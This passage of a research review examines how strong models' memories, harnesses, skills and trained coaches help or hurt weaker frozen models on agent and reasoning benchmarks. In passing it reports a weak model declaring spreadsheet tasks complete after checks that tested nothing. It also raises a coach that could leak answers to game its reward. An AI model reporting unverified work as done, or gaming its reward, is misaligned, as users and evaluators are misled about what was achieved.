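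Kim and colleagues built the memory for all their main results from the same tasks they used for testing. On AppWorld, Qwen3-4B rose from 14.88% to 49.40%, just below the writer's 50%, and its average number of steps fell from 23.8 to 14.9. Qwen3-8B rose from 25.60% to 51.79%, Google's Gemma 4 E4B from 24.40% to 54.17%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 8.93% to 27.38%. The four readers gained an average of 27.2 points on AppWorld, 11.2 on BFCL V3, which tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right inputs, and 3.4 on ToolSandbox, where the agent also talks to a simulated user.

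Two readers outscored their writer on AppWorld, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the readers don't merely imitate it. The scores support this only weakly. A reader that copied stored solutions perfectly would reach about 50%, so Gemma must have solved some tasks that the writer failed. But those tasks account for only about four points, and copying could explain much of the rest.

To address this, they ran two more tests with Qwen3-4B. In one, the software could retrieve entries from every task except the current one. In the other, they built the memory from about 70% of the tasks and tested the reader on the rest. The table shows the percentage of AppWorld tasks solved.

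| Memory | Own task's entries allowed | Own task's entries excluded | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.88 | 14.88 | 16.07 |
| Workflow | 22.02 | 23.21 | 21.43 |
| Workflow and subtask | 47.02 | 40.48 | 39.29 |
| All three | 49.40 | 46.43 | 41.07 |

Most of the full 34.5-point gain remains when the software excludes a task's own entries (31.6 points) and on held-out tasks (25 points), where the memory is also smaller. The loss comes from the subtask memory, which adds 25 points when it includes code from the task being attempted and about 17 when it doesn't. The plans help about as much either way, as one would expect, since they have placeholders where the code has actual values.

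The effect of overlap varies between benchmarks. On BFCL V3, Qwen3-4B scored 15.5% without memory, 38.5% when memory included entries from the task it was attempting, and 31% when those entries were excluded. On ToolSandbox, it scored slightly higher with those entries excluded (23.3%) than with them included (20.2%).

Even the stricter AppWorld tests may let the reader reuse code from closely related tasks. *ExpHarness* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the 168 tasks as coming from 56 scenarios, or three per scenario. Excluding a task's own entries from the memory still leaves those from the other two tasks in its scenario, which may need nearly the same code. The held-out percentages are consistent with a test set of 56 tasks, of which the reader solved 9 without memory and 23 with it. Since 56 isn't a multiple of three, the split probably put tasks from at least one scenario on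 both sides. The tests show that the memory helps with tasks it doesn't contain, but not how well it would work on an unfamiliar kind of task.

### When the reader writes its own memory

Kim and colleagues also gave each reader a memory made from its own successes. On AppWorld this hardly helped. Qwen3-4B went from 14.88% to 16.07%, which is two more tasks out of 168, and Llama's score didn't change. (The 16.07% in the table above is from a separate measurement.) Qwen3-4B had solved only 25 tasks on its own, so its memory consisted of tasks it could already do.

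On BFCL V3, the readers' own memories worked much better. Qwen3-4B rose from 15.5% to 27% with its own memory and to 38.5% with GPT-5-mini's. Gemma rose from 37.25% to 44.5% with its own and to 46% with GPT-5-mini's. The difference between the two memories was only 1.5 points for Gemma and 2.5 points for Qwen3-8B, so Kim and colleagues' description of the self-written memories as substantially worse on both benchmarks doesn't fit these two models on BFCL V3.

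The likely reason is that GPT-5-mini isn't stronger than these two readers on BFCL V3, where it scores 36.5%, slightly less than either of them without memory. A reader that already succeeds fairly often can collect useful examples by itself, so a stronger writer matters most when the reader rarely succeeds. In the MAGE results, too, the reader's own correct answers were very valuable.

But drawing the memory from a stronger model isn't enough to ensure that it helps a weaker one. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini's trajectories to three existing memory systems, and Qwen3-4B scored between 10.7% and 16.7% on AppWorld with them. ReasoningBank, which retrieves a single general insight for each task, produced the lowest score, below Qwen3-4B's result without memory.

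### Prose against code

The clearest evidence on the form of guidance comes from Kim and colleagues, who rewrote the worked steps in a subtask memory from code into prose descriptions. Qwen3-4B solved 49.40% of the AppWorld tasks with the code and 23.21% with the prose, which was no better than the 24.11% it solved without any subtask memory.

By contrast, Qwen3-4B did better with the plans written in prose (49.40%) than in code (44.05%). For function memory, code was slightly better than prose (49.40% against 47.62%).

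Kim and colleagues explain that a small model can follow an executable example more reliably than an abstract description, while a general strategy is easier to express in words. In the Venmo task, for example, "Keep only this month's requests" is a good instruction for a model that can write the date comparison, but Qwen3-4B repeatedly failed to write it. With a code example, the model doesn't have to turn the instruction into working Python itself.

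The comparison between prose and code used only tasks that overlapped with the memory, where the reader could copy the code almost unchanged. Code from other tasks still added about 17 points, so code would probably still beat prose without the overlap, but by less than 26 points. The result is also limited because AppWorld tasks require the reader to write code. On BFCL V3, where the reader only has to issue function calls, the prose plan alone raised Qwen3-4B from 15.5% to 35.5%, and the worked steps added just two points. Guidance seems to work best when its form is closest to what the reader has to produce.

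More material can also hurt performance. Adding function memory to the other two memories lowered Llama's AppWorld score from 30.36% to 27.38%, although it helped the other readers slightly.

### When the code replaces the reader

In Agent Memory Distillation, the weaker model sees code and then writes its own. A strong model can go further and write a harness, which is code that runs around the weaker model. The harness controls what the model receives and what happens to its answer, and it can also answer a question without calling the model.

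Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, studied harnesses for theory-of-mind questions, which are about what people in a story know, believe or want. A typical question is whether someone who has left the room knows that an object has since moved. They used four benchmarks with 3,900 questions in total.

The writer gets 195 sample questions with answers and a way of calling the reader, and it can build anything with them. It writes a harness, tests it on the sample and revises the code based on the errors, using about five trials on average. The researchers then run the finished harness on the full set without the writer. The full set seems to include the 195 sample questions, but they make up only 5% of it, so overlap is a much smaller concern than in Kim and colleagues' main results.

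The reader, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 0.49 when called directly. It averaged 0.76 across 57 runs with different harness writers and settings, and every run beat the direct calls. GPT-5.5 wrote the harnesses in six of those runs, which averaged 0.875 and included the highest score, 0.91. With a harness that human researchers had designed for this kind of question, the same reader scored 0.94.

These improvements are large, but code and fixed rules now answer many of the questions instead of the reader. Qian and colleagues examined runs that recorded how the harness reached each answer. In the best run, code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions. In a run with Claude Opus 4.7 as writer, they answered essentially all of the questions, so GPT-5.4-mini contributed almost nothing to that run's score of 0.879. Runs in which code answered more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation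 of 0.72.

How far this is possible depends on the questions. In BigToM, the answer usually depends on whether a character saw a change, which a program can often find in the text. Code answered about 94% of those questions on average, compared with about 36% in MuMA-ToM, which involves several people's goals and their beliefs about each other's goals.

Some harnesses did help the reader itself, for example by sending each kind of question to a suitable prompt or by extracting who had seen what before asking for an answer. In one run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as writer, code answered 46% of the questions and the overall score was 0.870. Even if all the code's answers were correct, GPT-5.4-mini must have answered roughly three-quarters of the rest correctly, well above its original score of 0.49. However, the questions left for it weren't a random selection.

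Part of the gain may come from fixing unreadable answers or misread questions, rather than from guidance or computation. Each question in MMToM-QA has two possible answers, so guessing or weak reasoning alone would score about 0.5, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.41 without a harness. The model may have given answers that the scoring software couldn't read, or confused questions about the most likely explanation with questions about the least likely one. Harnesses with special handling for questions about the least likely explanation scored 0.09 higher on average than those without. All 57 harnesses enforced an answer format, so the effect of that alone can't be measured.

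GPT-5.4-mini also built harnesses for itself. These averaged 0.68 and improved its score half as much as GPT-5.5's harnesses did. On AppWorld, by contrast, Qwen3-4B gained almost nothing from its own memory. One difference is that GPT-5.4-mini could test its ideas on sample questions with answers. Another is that a rule discovered once can work on hundreds of similar questions. A more careful writer still produced much better harnesses. Opus 4.7's averaged 0.71 at its lowest reasoning setting and 0.86 at its highest, and they contained more code.

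Qian and colleagues argue that finding such rules isn't cheating, because discovering a task's structure from a few examples is part of the writer's skill. That is reasonable, and a company that only needs the questions answered may not care which component answers them. But which component answers does matter for the claim that a strong model can pass its ability to a weak one. In terms of the formula for the reader's expected reward, a question that code answers doesn't test the reader, so only the questions that reach the reader show whether guidance made it more capable.

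Moving work into code also changes how the system fails. Scores differed most between repeated runs when harnesses relied on fixed rules, because one logical error could move a benchmark's score by tens of points. Rules can also interfere with a model that doesn't need them. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger reader, scored 0.82 on Hi-ToM without a harness and averaged 0.77 with one.

### Learning which guidance to show

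Kim and colleagues improved the entries in the memory and chose among them mainly by similarity. Two graph memories instead learn from results which entries to select: ExpHarness and the trainable graph memory in *From Experience to Strategy* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

| | ExpHarness | Trainable graph memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Skills from successes, lessons from failures | Past questions, decision paths, strategies |
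| Edges | Link entries with similar text | Link questions to paths, and paths to strategies |
| What the system learns | A usefulness value for each entry, and how to search | A weight for each edge |
| Writer | Qwen2.5-3B or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o |
| Frozen readers | Llama 3B and 8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B |

In ExpHarness, the search begins with the ten entries most similar to the task and spreads along links to related ones. For each task, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, sets how far the search spreads and how much weight past usefulness gets relative to similarity. The ten best entries go into the reader's prompt. Feng and colleagues train this small model by reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that lead to good results. The system therefore needs training, even though the reader is frozen.

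To learn what is useful, the software has the reader attempt each training task twice, with and without the retrieved entries. The reward r and the new usefulness value u′ of each retrieved entry are:

r = (s_with − s_without) + η s_with

u′ = (1 − β) u + β r

Here s_with and s_without are the two scores, u is the old value, and Feng and colleagues set η to 1 and β to 0.1. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, entries get a reward of 2 for turning a failure into a success and −1 for turning a success into a failure. But entries retrieved for a task that the reader solves with or without them still get 1, so an irrelevant entry can gain a high value by being retrieved for easy tasks. All ten entries share the same reward, so one helpful entry raises the value of the other nine. Feng and colleagues acknowledge both points, and describe the value as a record of shared rewards, not a measure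 of what each entry caused.

When the graph exceeds 2,000 entries, the software removes those with low usefulness that it has seldom retrieved.

The trainable graph memory assigns credit more precisely. GPT-4o converts each of the reader's attempts into a path, which is a standardised description of how the attempt went. A path might start with a gap in the reader's knowledge, continue through planning and a search, and end in a wrong answer. If the reader both succeeded and failed on the same question, GPT-4o compares the paths and writes a general strategy that might explain the difference. If the reader only failed, the system uses strategies from successful attempts at similar questions.

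For a new question q, the system scores a strategy m by adding up all the routes that lead to it:

score(m | q) = Σ sim(q, q_i) · w(q_i, t_j) · w(t_j, m)

Here q_i is a past question, t_j is a path taken on it, sim is the similarity between the past and current questions, and w is the weight of an edge. A past question with a similarity of 0.8, connected through two edges with weights of 0.5, would add 0.2. During training, the system picks one strategy, favoring those with higher scores, and has the reader answer with and without it. The system strengthens the edges that led to the strategy if it improves the result and weakens them if it makes the result worse. Unlike in ExpHarness, a strategy gets no reward if it makes no difference, and strategies don't share rewards.

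ExpHarness has the larger gains. On ALFWorld and AppWorld together, Qwen3-32B rose from 25.1% without memory to 53.4%, against 44.0% for the best competing method. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 38.3% to 62.3%, against 55.3%. The AppWorld part builds the memory from the benchmark's separate training tasks, so these scores don't have the overlap problem. It is less clear that the links caused the gains. Replacing the graph with a flat list caused the largest drop, but that version also ignored the usefulness values. Turning off only the spread along the links also lowered the scores.

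Xia and colleagues built their graph from 1,000 HotpotQA questions and trained its weights on another 5,000. They then tested the readers, which could search Wikipedia, on HotpotQA and six other question-answering benchmarks. The average exact-match score rose from 33.4% to 36.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.9% to 35.1% for Qwen3-4B.

The gain for the smaller model is probably overstated. Nearly half of it comes from PopQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions, where the score rose from 15.7% to 39.3%. The 15.7% baseline is exactly what Qwen3-4B scored without a search tool, whereas search nearly doubled Qwen3-8B's score. Either the smaller model got no benefit from searching or the baseline is wrong. Without PopQA, its average gain falls from 7.2 points to 4.5.

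Xia and colleagues' strategies are also much more abstract than Kim and colleagues' code. In one example, the reader was asked to name a law connected with Article 23 of Macau's Basic Law. Without memory, it answered "National Security Law". The retrieved strategy was to recognise when the reader's own knowledge was sufficient and to check the wording of the answer. With it, the reader gave the full name, "Macau National Security Law", which matched the reference. Such advice can apply to almost any question, which may be why a memory built from one benchmark helped on others. However, it can't supply a fact or procedure that the reader lacks.

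Neither system gives much evidence about the value of a stronger writer. In ExpHarness, the entries summarise the reader's own attempts, and the model that writes them often isn't stronger than the reader. Qwen2.5-3B writes for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writes both for itself and for Qwen3-32B. Judging by scores without memory, the writer is clearly stronger only when Gemini writes for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B gained 28.3 points from Gemini's notes, while Gemini gained 24 from its own but had less room to improve.

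Feng and colleagues also moved memories from larger readers to smaller ones. The smaller readers did worse with the transferred memories than with memories built from their own attempts, much as in EvoMoSkill. The comparison doesn't include smaller readers with no memory, so it doesn't show whether the transferred memories helped.

In the trainable graph memory, GPT-4o is stronger than both readers, but it only interprets their attempts and never solves the tasks. When Xia and colleagues rebuilt the graph with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the averages changed by less than one point. They didn't have the readers write their own strategies, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a stronger model.

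## When a weak reader cannot use strong guidance

A memory written by a stronger model can make a weak reader perform worse than it would with no memory. The entries may reflect approaches that work only for the stronger model, omit steps that the stronger model takes without being told, or require something the reader can't do. Even good entries can interfere with each other when the prompt contains too many.

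### The same memory with two readers

*MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one model reads a memory built from another model's work. The strong model was Qwen2.5-32B, and the weak readers were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each solved task, the basic memory recorded the problem type, the general steps and a reusable template. The mathematics memories came from 1,000 problems, and the test used 500 others.

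The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. The last two rows use a different method of writing entries, explained below.

| Source of the memory | Qwen 7B, MATH500 | Qwen 7B, HumanEval | Llama 8B, MATH500 | Llama 8B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.2 | 42.7 | 27.4 | 29.3 |
| The reader's own attempts | 60.0 | 42.7 | 29.2 | 42.7 |
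| The 32B model's attempts | 50.6 | 34.1 | 18.8 | 34.1 |
| Contrast between two of the reader's attempts | 58.4 | 73.3 | 23.6 | 43.9 |
| Contrast between the reader and the 32B model | 67.0 | 74.4 | 42.4 | 48.8 |

With the 32B model's memory, Qwen 7B scored 50.6% on MATH500, below its unaided 52.2%. The difference is only eight questions out of 500, so it could be chance. With its own memory, Qwen 7B answered 47 more questions correctly than with the 32B model's, a gap that is less likely to be chance. The 32B model's memory raised that model's own score from 63.8% to 69.6%, so the memory wasn't bad in itself.

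Llama's score fell further on MATH500, from 27.4% to 18.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it fell from 73.0% to 56.6%. Memory that Llama wrote itself also lowered its GSM8K score, to 63.2%, so more than half of that loss seems to come from giving Llama this kind of note, whichever model wrote it.

Chang and colleagues argue that a trajectory mixes what the task requires with the model's preferred methods and shortcuts, and that a memory built from one model passes on both. This fits the EvoMoSkill result, in which every model did best with the skill library built for it. However, Chang and colleagues didn't check which entries misled the readers. The 32B model may have used methods that are too hard for a smaller model, and we can't tell from the scores whether the cause was this difficulty or a mismatch of habits.

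### Learning from the difference between two attempts

MemCollab tries to filter out the writer's habits by comparing two models' attempts at the same task. Because the task is the same, whatever separates a correct attempt from a failed one is more likely to matter than either model's style.

The software first picks the better attempt, which is the strongest model's unless that one is wrong and another model's is right. The strongest model then compares the two attempts and writes short rules, each with something to do and something to avoid. In one probability problem, the worse attempt treated the events as independent, while the better one worked out how earlier events changed the chances of later ones. The resulting rule helped a reader that had made the same mistake on another problem.

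Every rule is labeled with its task's category and the names of the two models compared. A model classifies each new task, and the software keeps only the rules from the same category that came from a comparison involving the current reader. It then finds the three source tasks most similar to the new one and adds up to three rules from each to the prompt.

These rules raised Qwen 7B to 67.0% on MATH500 and Llama to 42.4%. The 32B model also improved, from 63.8% to 73.8%, which is more than it gained from its own memory.

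The stronger partner's contribution to these gains varied widely. On HumanEval, Qwen 7B reached 73.3% with rules from two of its own attempts, about a point below its score with the 32B model's help, so nearly all of that gain came from comparing attempts. The stronger partner mattered more on MATH500. Llama did worse there with rules from its own attempts than with no memory, perhaps because it usually had no correct attempt to learn from.

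Qwen 7B also improved when Chang and colleagues paired it with Llama, even though Llama is much weaker at mathematics. Qwen's score on MATH500 rose to 63.8%, which gave it most of the improvement it had made with the 32B model. Llama gained only three points from the same pairing.

Qwen 7B's HumanEval score also depended on which model compared the attempts and wrote the rules. It scored 74.4% with rules from the 32B model, 65.9% with its own, and 63.4% with Llama's. The stronger writer's rules helped most, but the weaker writers' rules still produced roughly two-thirds to three-quarters as much gain.

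A further test casts some doubt on the explanation. On MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, Qwen 7B scored 47.9% without memory and 57.6% with MemCollab. When the researchers swapped the labels, presenting the worse attempt to the writer as the better one, the reader still scored 52.9%. About half of the gain therefore didn't depend on knowing which attempt was better. The writer may have recognised the sounder reasoning despite the label, or the two attempts may often have been equally good. If the strong model and its partner are both wrong, the normal rule also labels a failed attempt as the better one.

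### Whether a stronger writer helps more

If a capable writer can produce unsuitable notes, an even more capable one may not help. Kim and colleagues tested four writers with Agent Memory Distillation, which stores plans, worked steps and function calls. The table shows the percentage of AppWorld tasks solved.

| Writer | Writer alone | Qwen3-4B with its memory | Qwen3-8B with its memory |
|---|---|---|---|
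| No writer | – | 14.88 | 25.60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.42 | 29.76 | 39.29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.00 | 49.40 | 51.79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.55 | 38.10 | 57.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.08 | 47.02 | 58.93 |

Qwen3-8B always did better with memory from a stronger writer. Qwen3-4B did best with GPT-5-mini's memory, although GPT-5.5 is 41 points stronger. The gap between Qwen3-4B's results with those two memories was about four tasks out of 168, which is too small to show that GPT-5-mini is the better teacher, but the smaller reader gained nothing from GPT-5.5's extra ability. DeepSeek also outperforms GPT-5-mini by a wide margin, yet its memory was clearly worse for Qwen3-4B, by 11 points.

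These runs again build the memory from the test tasks, which probably explains part of this pattern. GPT-5-mini's memory held solutions to 84 tasks, and the two readers solved about 83 and 87. With GPT-5.5 as writer, the memory held solutions to about 153, but the readers solved only about 79 and 99. The readers may have been running out of examples to follow in GPT-5-mini's memory, but they had plenty in GPT-5.5's, where their own ability set the limit.

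Coverage can't explain why DeepSeek's solutions were so much less useful to the 4B model. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how well a particular writer and reader fit together, but don't identify what makes a good fit. DeepSeek's code may have been longer or relied on techniques that the 4B model couldn't reproduce.

The reader's size also matters. With GPT-5-mini's memory, Qwen3 models with 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters solved 21.43%, 49.40%, 51.79% and 52.68% of the tasks, respectively. The 1.7B model solved fewer than half as many tasks as the 4B model, even though the memory contained worked solutions to half of them.

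In MAGE, the graph system, the ranking of the three Claude writers also varies. Yang and colleagues report results with graphs from all three for 15 pairings of a reader and a benchmark. Graphs by Opus, the largest writer, gave the best score in nine pairings, and Sonnet's did in the other six. Most differences between the two are a few points, and several are no larger than the variation between runs. For example, Qwen3-8B averaged 85.1% on RealMath with Sonnet's graphs and 82.8% with Opus's, with standard deviations of 6.7 and 3.5 points.

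Haiku, the smallest writer, never gave the best score. It fell furthest behind on STBench, the benchmark on places, routes and times, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.5% with Haiku's graphs and 52.1% with Sonnet's. So a writer can be too weak for the job, but beyond a certain level, a stronger writer doesn't reliably improve the reader's score.

On WebShop, the simulated online shop, Llama scored about zero with every writer because it couldn't reliably produce actions in a format that the shop's software could read. Better advice about shopping couldn't fix this formatting problem. Qwen3-8B completed between 77% and 84% of the purchases, depending on the writer.

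### Too many entries in the prompt

Retrieving more entries to make up for a poor match can make the results worse. Kim and colleagues varied the number of entries retrieved from each kind of memory, with Qwen3-4B as the reader. Its AppWorld score fell from 49.40% with one entry of worked steps per subtask to 33.34% with five. Extra plans lowered it less, and extra function examples made little difference.

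With five entries for each of up to six subtasks, the prompt can contain 30 pieces of code. Kim and colleagues suggest that lower-ranked entries distract a small model. The overlap between the memory and the test probably exaggerates this effect, since the extra entries can draw the model away from the writer's solution to the same task. A second or third entry might help more on unfamiliar tasks, where the first is less certain to be the right one.

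MemCollab's results suggest as much. In tests on new problems, accuracy first rose as the software retrieved more rules, then fell, and the best number depended on the type of task. Chang and colleagues explain the rise with a formula for how much of the search remains:

ρ = (1 − k/b)^d

Here b is the number of directions open to the reader at each step, k is the number the rules exclude, and d is the number of steps. If the rules exclude one of five directions at each of four steps, ρ is 0.8⁴, so about 41% of the possible paths remain. But the formula assumes the reader obeys every rule and every rule is relevant. Under those assumptions more rules would always help, so the formula can't explain the fall. Chang and colleagues attribute the fall to a separate effect, in which weakly relevant rules spread the model's attention too thin.

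### Skills that help the strong and harm the weak

People often write and test skills with a strong model, then share them with users of other models. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark cited in Lan and colleagues' *Skill Transfer*, found that the same skills greatly improved some agents and barely helped others. *Skill Transfer* found that skills can also make an agent perform worse.

They gave published skills, including Anthropic's official one for spreadsheets, to strong and weak models on three benchmarks. SpreadsheetBench has spreadsheet edits that people requested on online forums, OfficeQA has questions that require calculations from historical US Treasury documents, and DABench has questions about data tables. The strong models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-122B, improved in all five of their tests, by between 1.3 and 8.5 points. The next table shows the percentage of tasks that the weak models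 passed.

| Reader and benchmark | No skill | Original skill | Adapted skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, SpreadsheetBench | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, OfficeQA | 17.1 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, DABench | 74.7 | 68.7 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SpreadsheetBench | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OfficeQA | 21.4 | 14.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, DABench | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, SpreadsheetBench | 22.0 | 15.5 | 26.0 |
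| Qwen3.5-2B, DABench | 19.3 | 7.3 | 22.0 |

The original skill lowered the weak model's score in six of the eight tests. On SpreadsheetBench, it lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 8.5 points and raised GPT-5.4's by the same amount.

Lan and colleagues attribute this to the steps that a skill leaves out. In one of their records, GPT-4.1-mini rebuilt a sheet in a workbook, then ran a script that recalculates the workbook and reports errors. The script found no errors, but it also found no formulas, so it did not test whether the values were right. The model accepted the result and finished. GPT-5.4, by contrast, typically reopened the saved file and looked at the cells it had changed.

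Later changes to the spreadsheet skill point to a second reason. The original required the agent always to write Excel formulas and never to insert calculated values. The adapted version makes an exception for users who ask for fixed values. A strong model can recognize when a user's request should override a general rule, but a weaker one may follow the rule to the letter. This could be how a skill lowers the weaker model's score below what it gets without the skill.

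### Comparing procedures step by step

To repair a skill, Lan and colleagues first have to find where the weak model's procedure differs from the strong model's. Raw trajectories are hard to compare because two models can do the same thing with different tools and words, so a language model converts each pair of trajectories into lists of typed steps.

Each step has one of six roles: setup, execution, validation, recovery from an error, output or other. It also has a more specific label, such as "formula repair", and details including the code, its output and the condition the agent used to judge the step complete. The model processes the strong and weak trajectories together so that equivalent steps get the same label.

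The software then calculates the graph edit distance between the lists, which is the lowest total cost of turning one into the other. It pairs steps in order and charges for every difference:

- 0 if the role and the label both match
- 0.5 if only the role matches
- 0.75 if only the label matches
- 1 if neither matches
- 1 for every step left without a partner

Suppose the strong model reads the request, writes a formula, reopens the file to check it and saves the result. The weak model reads the request, writes a fixed value and saves. The reading and saving steps match, so they add nothing to the distance. Writing a formula and writing a fixed value are different steps with the same role, so they add 0.5. The missing check adds 1, for a total distance of 1.5.

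To compare tasks of different lengths, Lan and colleagues divide the distance by the total number of steps in both lists. In the paper's example, each list has five steps and the distance is 4.0, so the normalised distance is 4.0 / (5 + 5) = 0.40.

The example's 0.40 is 80% of the maximum possible difference between two five-step procedures. Lan and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, with 1 for two procedures that have nothing in common, but two five-step procedures cannot reach 1. Pairing two unrelated steps adds 1 to the total, while leaving both unpaired adds 2, so the smallest total always comes from pairing them. The two procedures can therefore differ by at most 5, or 0.50 after normalisation.

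The distance is also a poor guide to success, because a weak model's step can match the strong model's in role and label and still be done badly. On SpreadsheetBench, the original skill cut GPT-5.4-mini's average distance from the strong model from 0.227 to 0.111, yet its pass rate fell from 48.0% to 39.5%. The adapted skill then raised the pass rate by 12 points, while the distance barely changed, from 0.111 to 0.095.

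### Diagnosing and patching a skill

The repairs depend on reading the steps more closely and sorting the differences into five types. The weak model may omit a step, do a step to a lower standard, add a harmful step, do steps in the wrong order or load the wrong skill. The unhelpful recalculation check is an example of a step done to a lower standard.

A diagnoser model groups similar gaps across the training tasks. It sends a gap for repair if the gap appears in at least one failed task, or in at least two tasks that the weak model passed anyway. The second condition identifies risky habits that haven't yet caused a failure. For each gap, the diagnoser proposes a kind of edit, such as a new mandatory instruction for an omitted step or a prohibition for a harmful one. A patcher model then makes all the edits in one pass. The weak model tries the tasks again, and the cycle repeats up to six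 times.

The diagnoser also checks whether the last edit worked. If a gap causes as many failures as before, the diagnoser has to propose a different kind of instruction instead of repeating the old one more firmly. If the gap causes more failures, the diagnoser first has to undo or narrow the edit.

One report on GPT-4.1-mini shows why this is necessary. An earlier edit had added an instruction to recalculate the workbook after every change. The model followed it but treated the recalculation as proof of success. In one of seven failed tasks, it only confirmed that the file existed. In another, it checked row 4 when the results were in row 3, and in a third, it ran a check that printed nothing, then declared the task complete. The diagnoser asked for a new procedure that requires the model to reopen the file twice, once for the formulas and once for the values, and inspect specific rows,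 including one that should not have changed.

The adapted skills beat both the original skills and no skill in all eight tests. The clearest success was on SpreadsheetBench, where GPT-4.1-mini passed 15.5% of tasks without a skill, 25.5% with the original and 48.5% with the adapted one. Elsewhere, much of the improvement over the original skills only made up for the harm they had caused. GPT-4.1-mini passed only one more OfficeQA task with the adapted skill than with no skill, and GPT-5.4-mini passed seven more of the 200 SpreadsheetBench tasks.

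Skill Transfer's comparison against a strong model helped more in some cases than in others. EvoSkill, which revises a skill using only the weak model's failures, brought GPT-4.1-mini to 36.5% on SpreadsheetBench, 12 points below Skill Transfer. For GPT-5.4-mini the difference was 1.5 points, and on DABench the two methods tied.

The adapted spreadsheet skill also raised accuracy on a related benchmark of questions about Wikipedia tables. GPT-4.1-mini answered 69.2% correctly with it, compared with 44.4% with the original skill. GPT-5.4-mini improved only from 75.6% to 77.6%. Neither model has a score without a skill, so part of GPT-4.1-mini's larger gain may again be because the original skill lowered its accuracy.

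The strong model also benefited from the adapted skills. GPT-5.4 passed 67.5% of the SpreadsheetBench tasks with the original skill, 76.5% with the version adapted for GPT-4.1-mini and 81.3% with the one for GPT-5.4-mini. Lan and colleagues suggest that it had been taking the unwritten steps only some of the time. This helps anyone who maintains one skill for several models, but it weakens the claim that the method closes the gap between them. GPT-5.4-mini gained 12 points from its adapted skill and GPT-5.4 gained almost 14 from the same text, so the gap between them grew slightly. In that case, the changes improved the skill for both models more than they tailored it to the weaker one.

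Lan and colleagues acknowledge that clearer instructions can't easily fix failures caused by a lack of ability. The OfficeQA results are consistent with this. GPT-5.4-mini reached 30.0% with its adapted skill, while GPT-5.4 scored 52.9% with no skill.

### Training the writer on the reader's success

Skill Transfer improves the text by using models to diagnose its faults. Another approach keeps the reader frozen and trains the writer, rewarding it whenever the reader succeeds.

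Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning*, trained writers they call coaches. The reader attempts a problem, the coach writes advice based on the attempt, and the reader tries again with the advice in its prompt. The coach and the reader start as copies of the same model, so neither is stronger at first.

The training method, GRPO, compares several pieces of advice about the same attempt. The reader tries each one, and a program scores the result, here as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The software then gives each piece of advice an advantage:

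advantage = (its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes advice more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight pieces of advice lead to success, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two successful pieces each get an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six get about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the coach learns nothing. The method can therefore only strengthen advice that the reader can already follow some of the time.

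The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. FrozenLake and Sokoban are text versions of simple grid games whose rules the reader has to discover by playing. Every column except the first shows the score for the second attempt.

| Reader and task | First attempt | Revising its own attempt | Untrained coach | Trained coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, FrozenLake | 7.4 | 36.5 | 23.4 | 65.4 |
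| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 3.8 | 10.6 | 7.6 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 61.4 | 54.3 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 67.7 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.8 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 82.9 |

On the games, the reader did better when it reread its own attempt than when it had advice from an untrained coach. The advice seems to have left out information that the reader could have used. Training the coach reversed this, adding 42 points on FrozenLake and 16 on Sokoban. Since the coach started out no more capable than the reader, the gain shows how much depends on learning what to tell a particular reader.

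On mathematics, training added only 1 to 4 points. Those gains are also harder to interpret because the reader retries the same problem, and the reward doesn't stop the coach from solving it and putting the answer in its advice.

To encourage lessons that carry over, Chen and colleagues also trained coaches with a reward based on how the reader did on different problems. On both games, these coaches' advice helped much more on new instances than advice from coaches rewarded for the reader's results on the original ones. This didn't work for mathematics, where a problem already states everything the reader needs to know and there are few hidden rules to pass on.

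They also looked for signs that the coach adapts to its reader, by measuring how probable the reader finds its own guided answer:

−(1/n) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens, problem, advice)

A token is a fragment of text, n is the number of tokens in the answer, and a lower value means that the reader finds the answer more probable. The value fell during training, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the coach had learned to write advice suited to the reader's own way of answering. But the value would also fall if the advice contained most of the solution, so the drop doesn't establish their conclusion. Giving the trained coach's advice to a different reader of similar ability would be a more direct test.

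In SEAM, the writer is weaker than the reader. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Experience Retrieval*, trained Qwen3-0.6B to guide two larger frozen readers, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They trained a separate writer for each reader, using 5,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, the writer produces an analysis of the difficulty, some relevant advice and a plan. It gets a reward when all three parts are present and the reader answers correctly.

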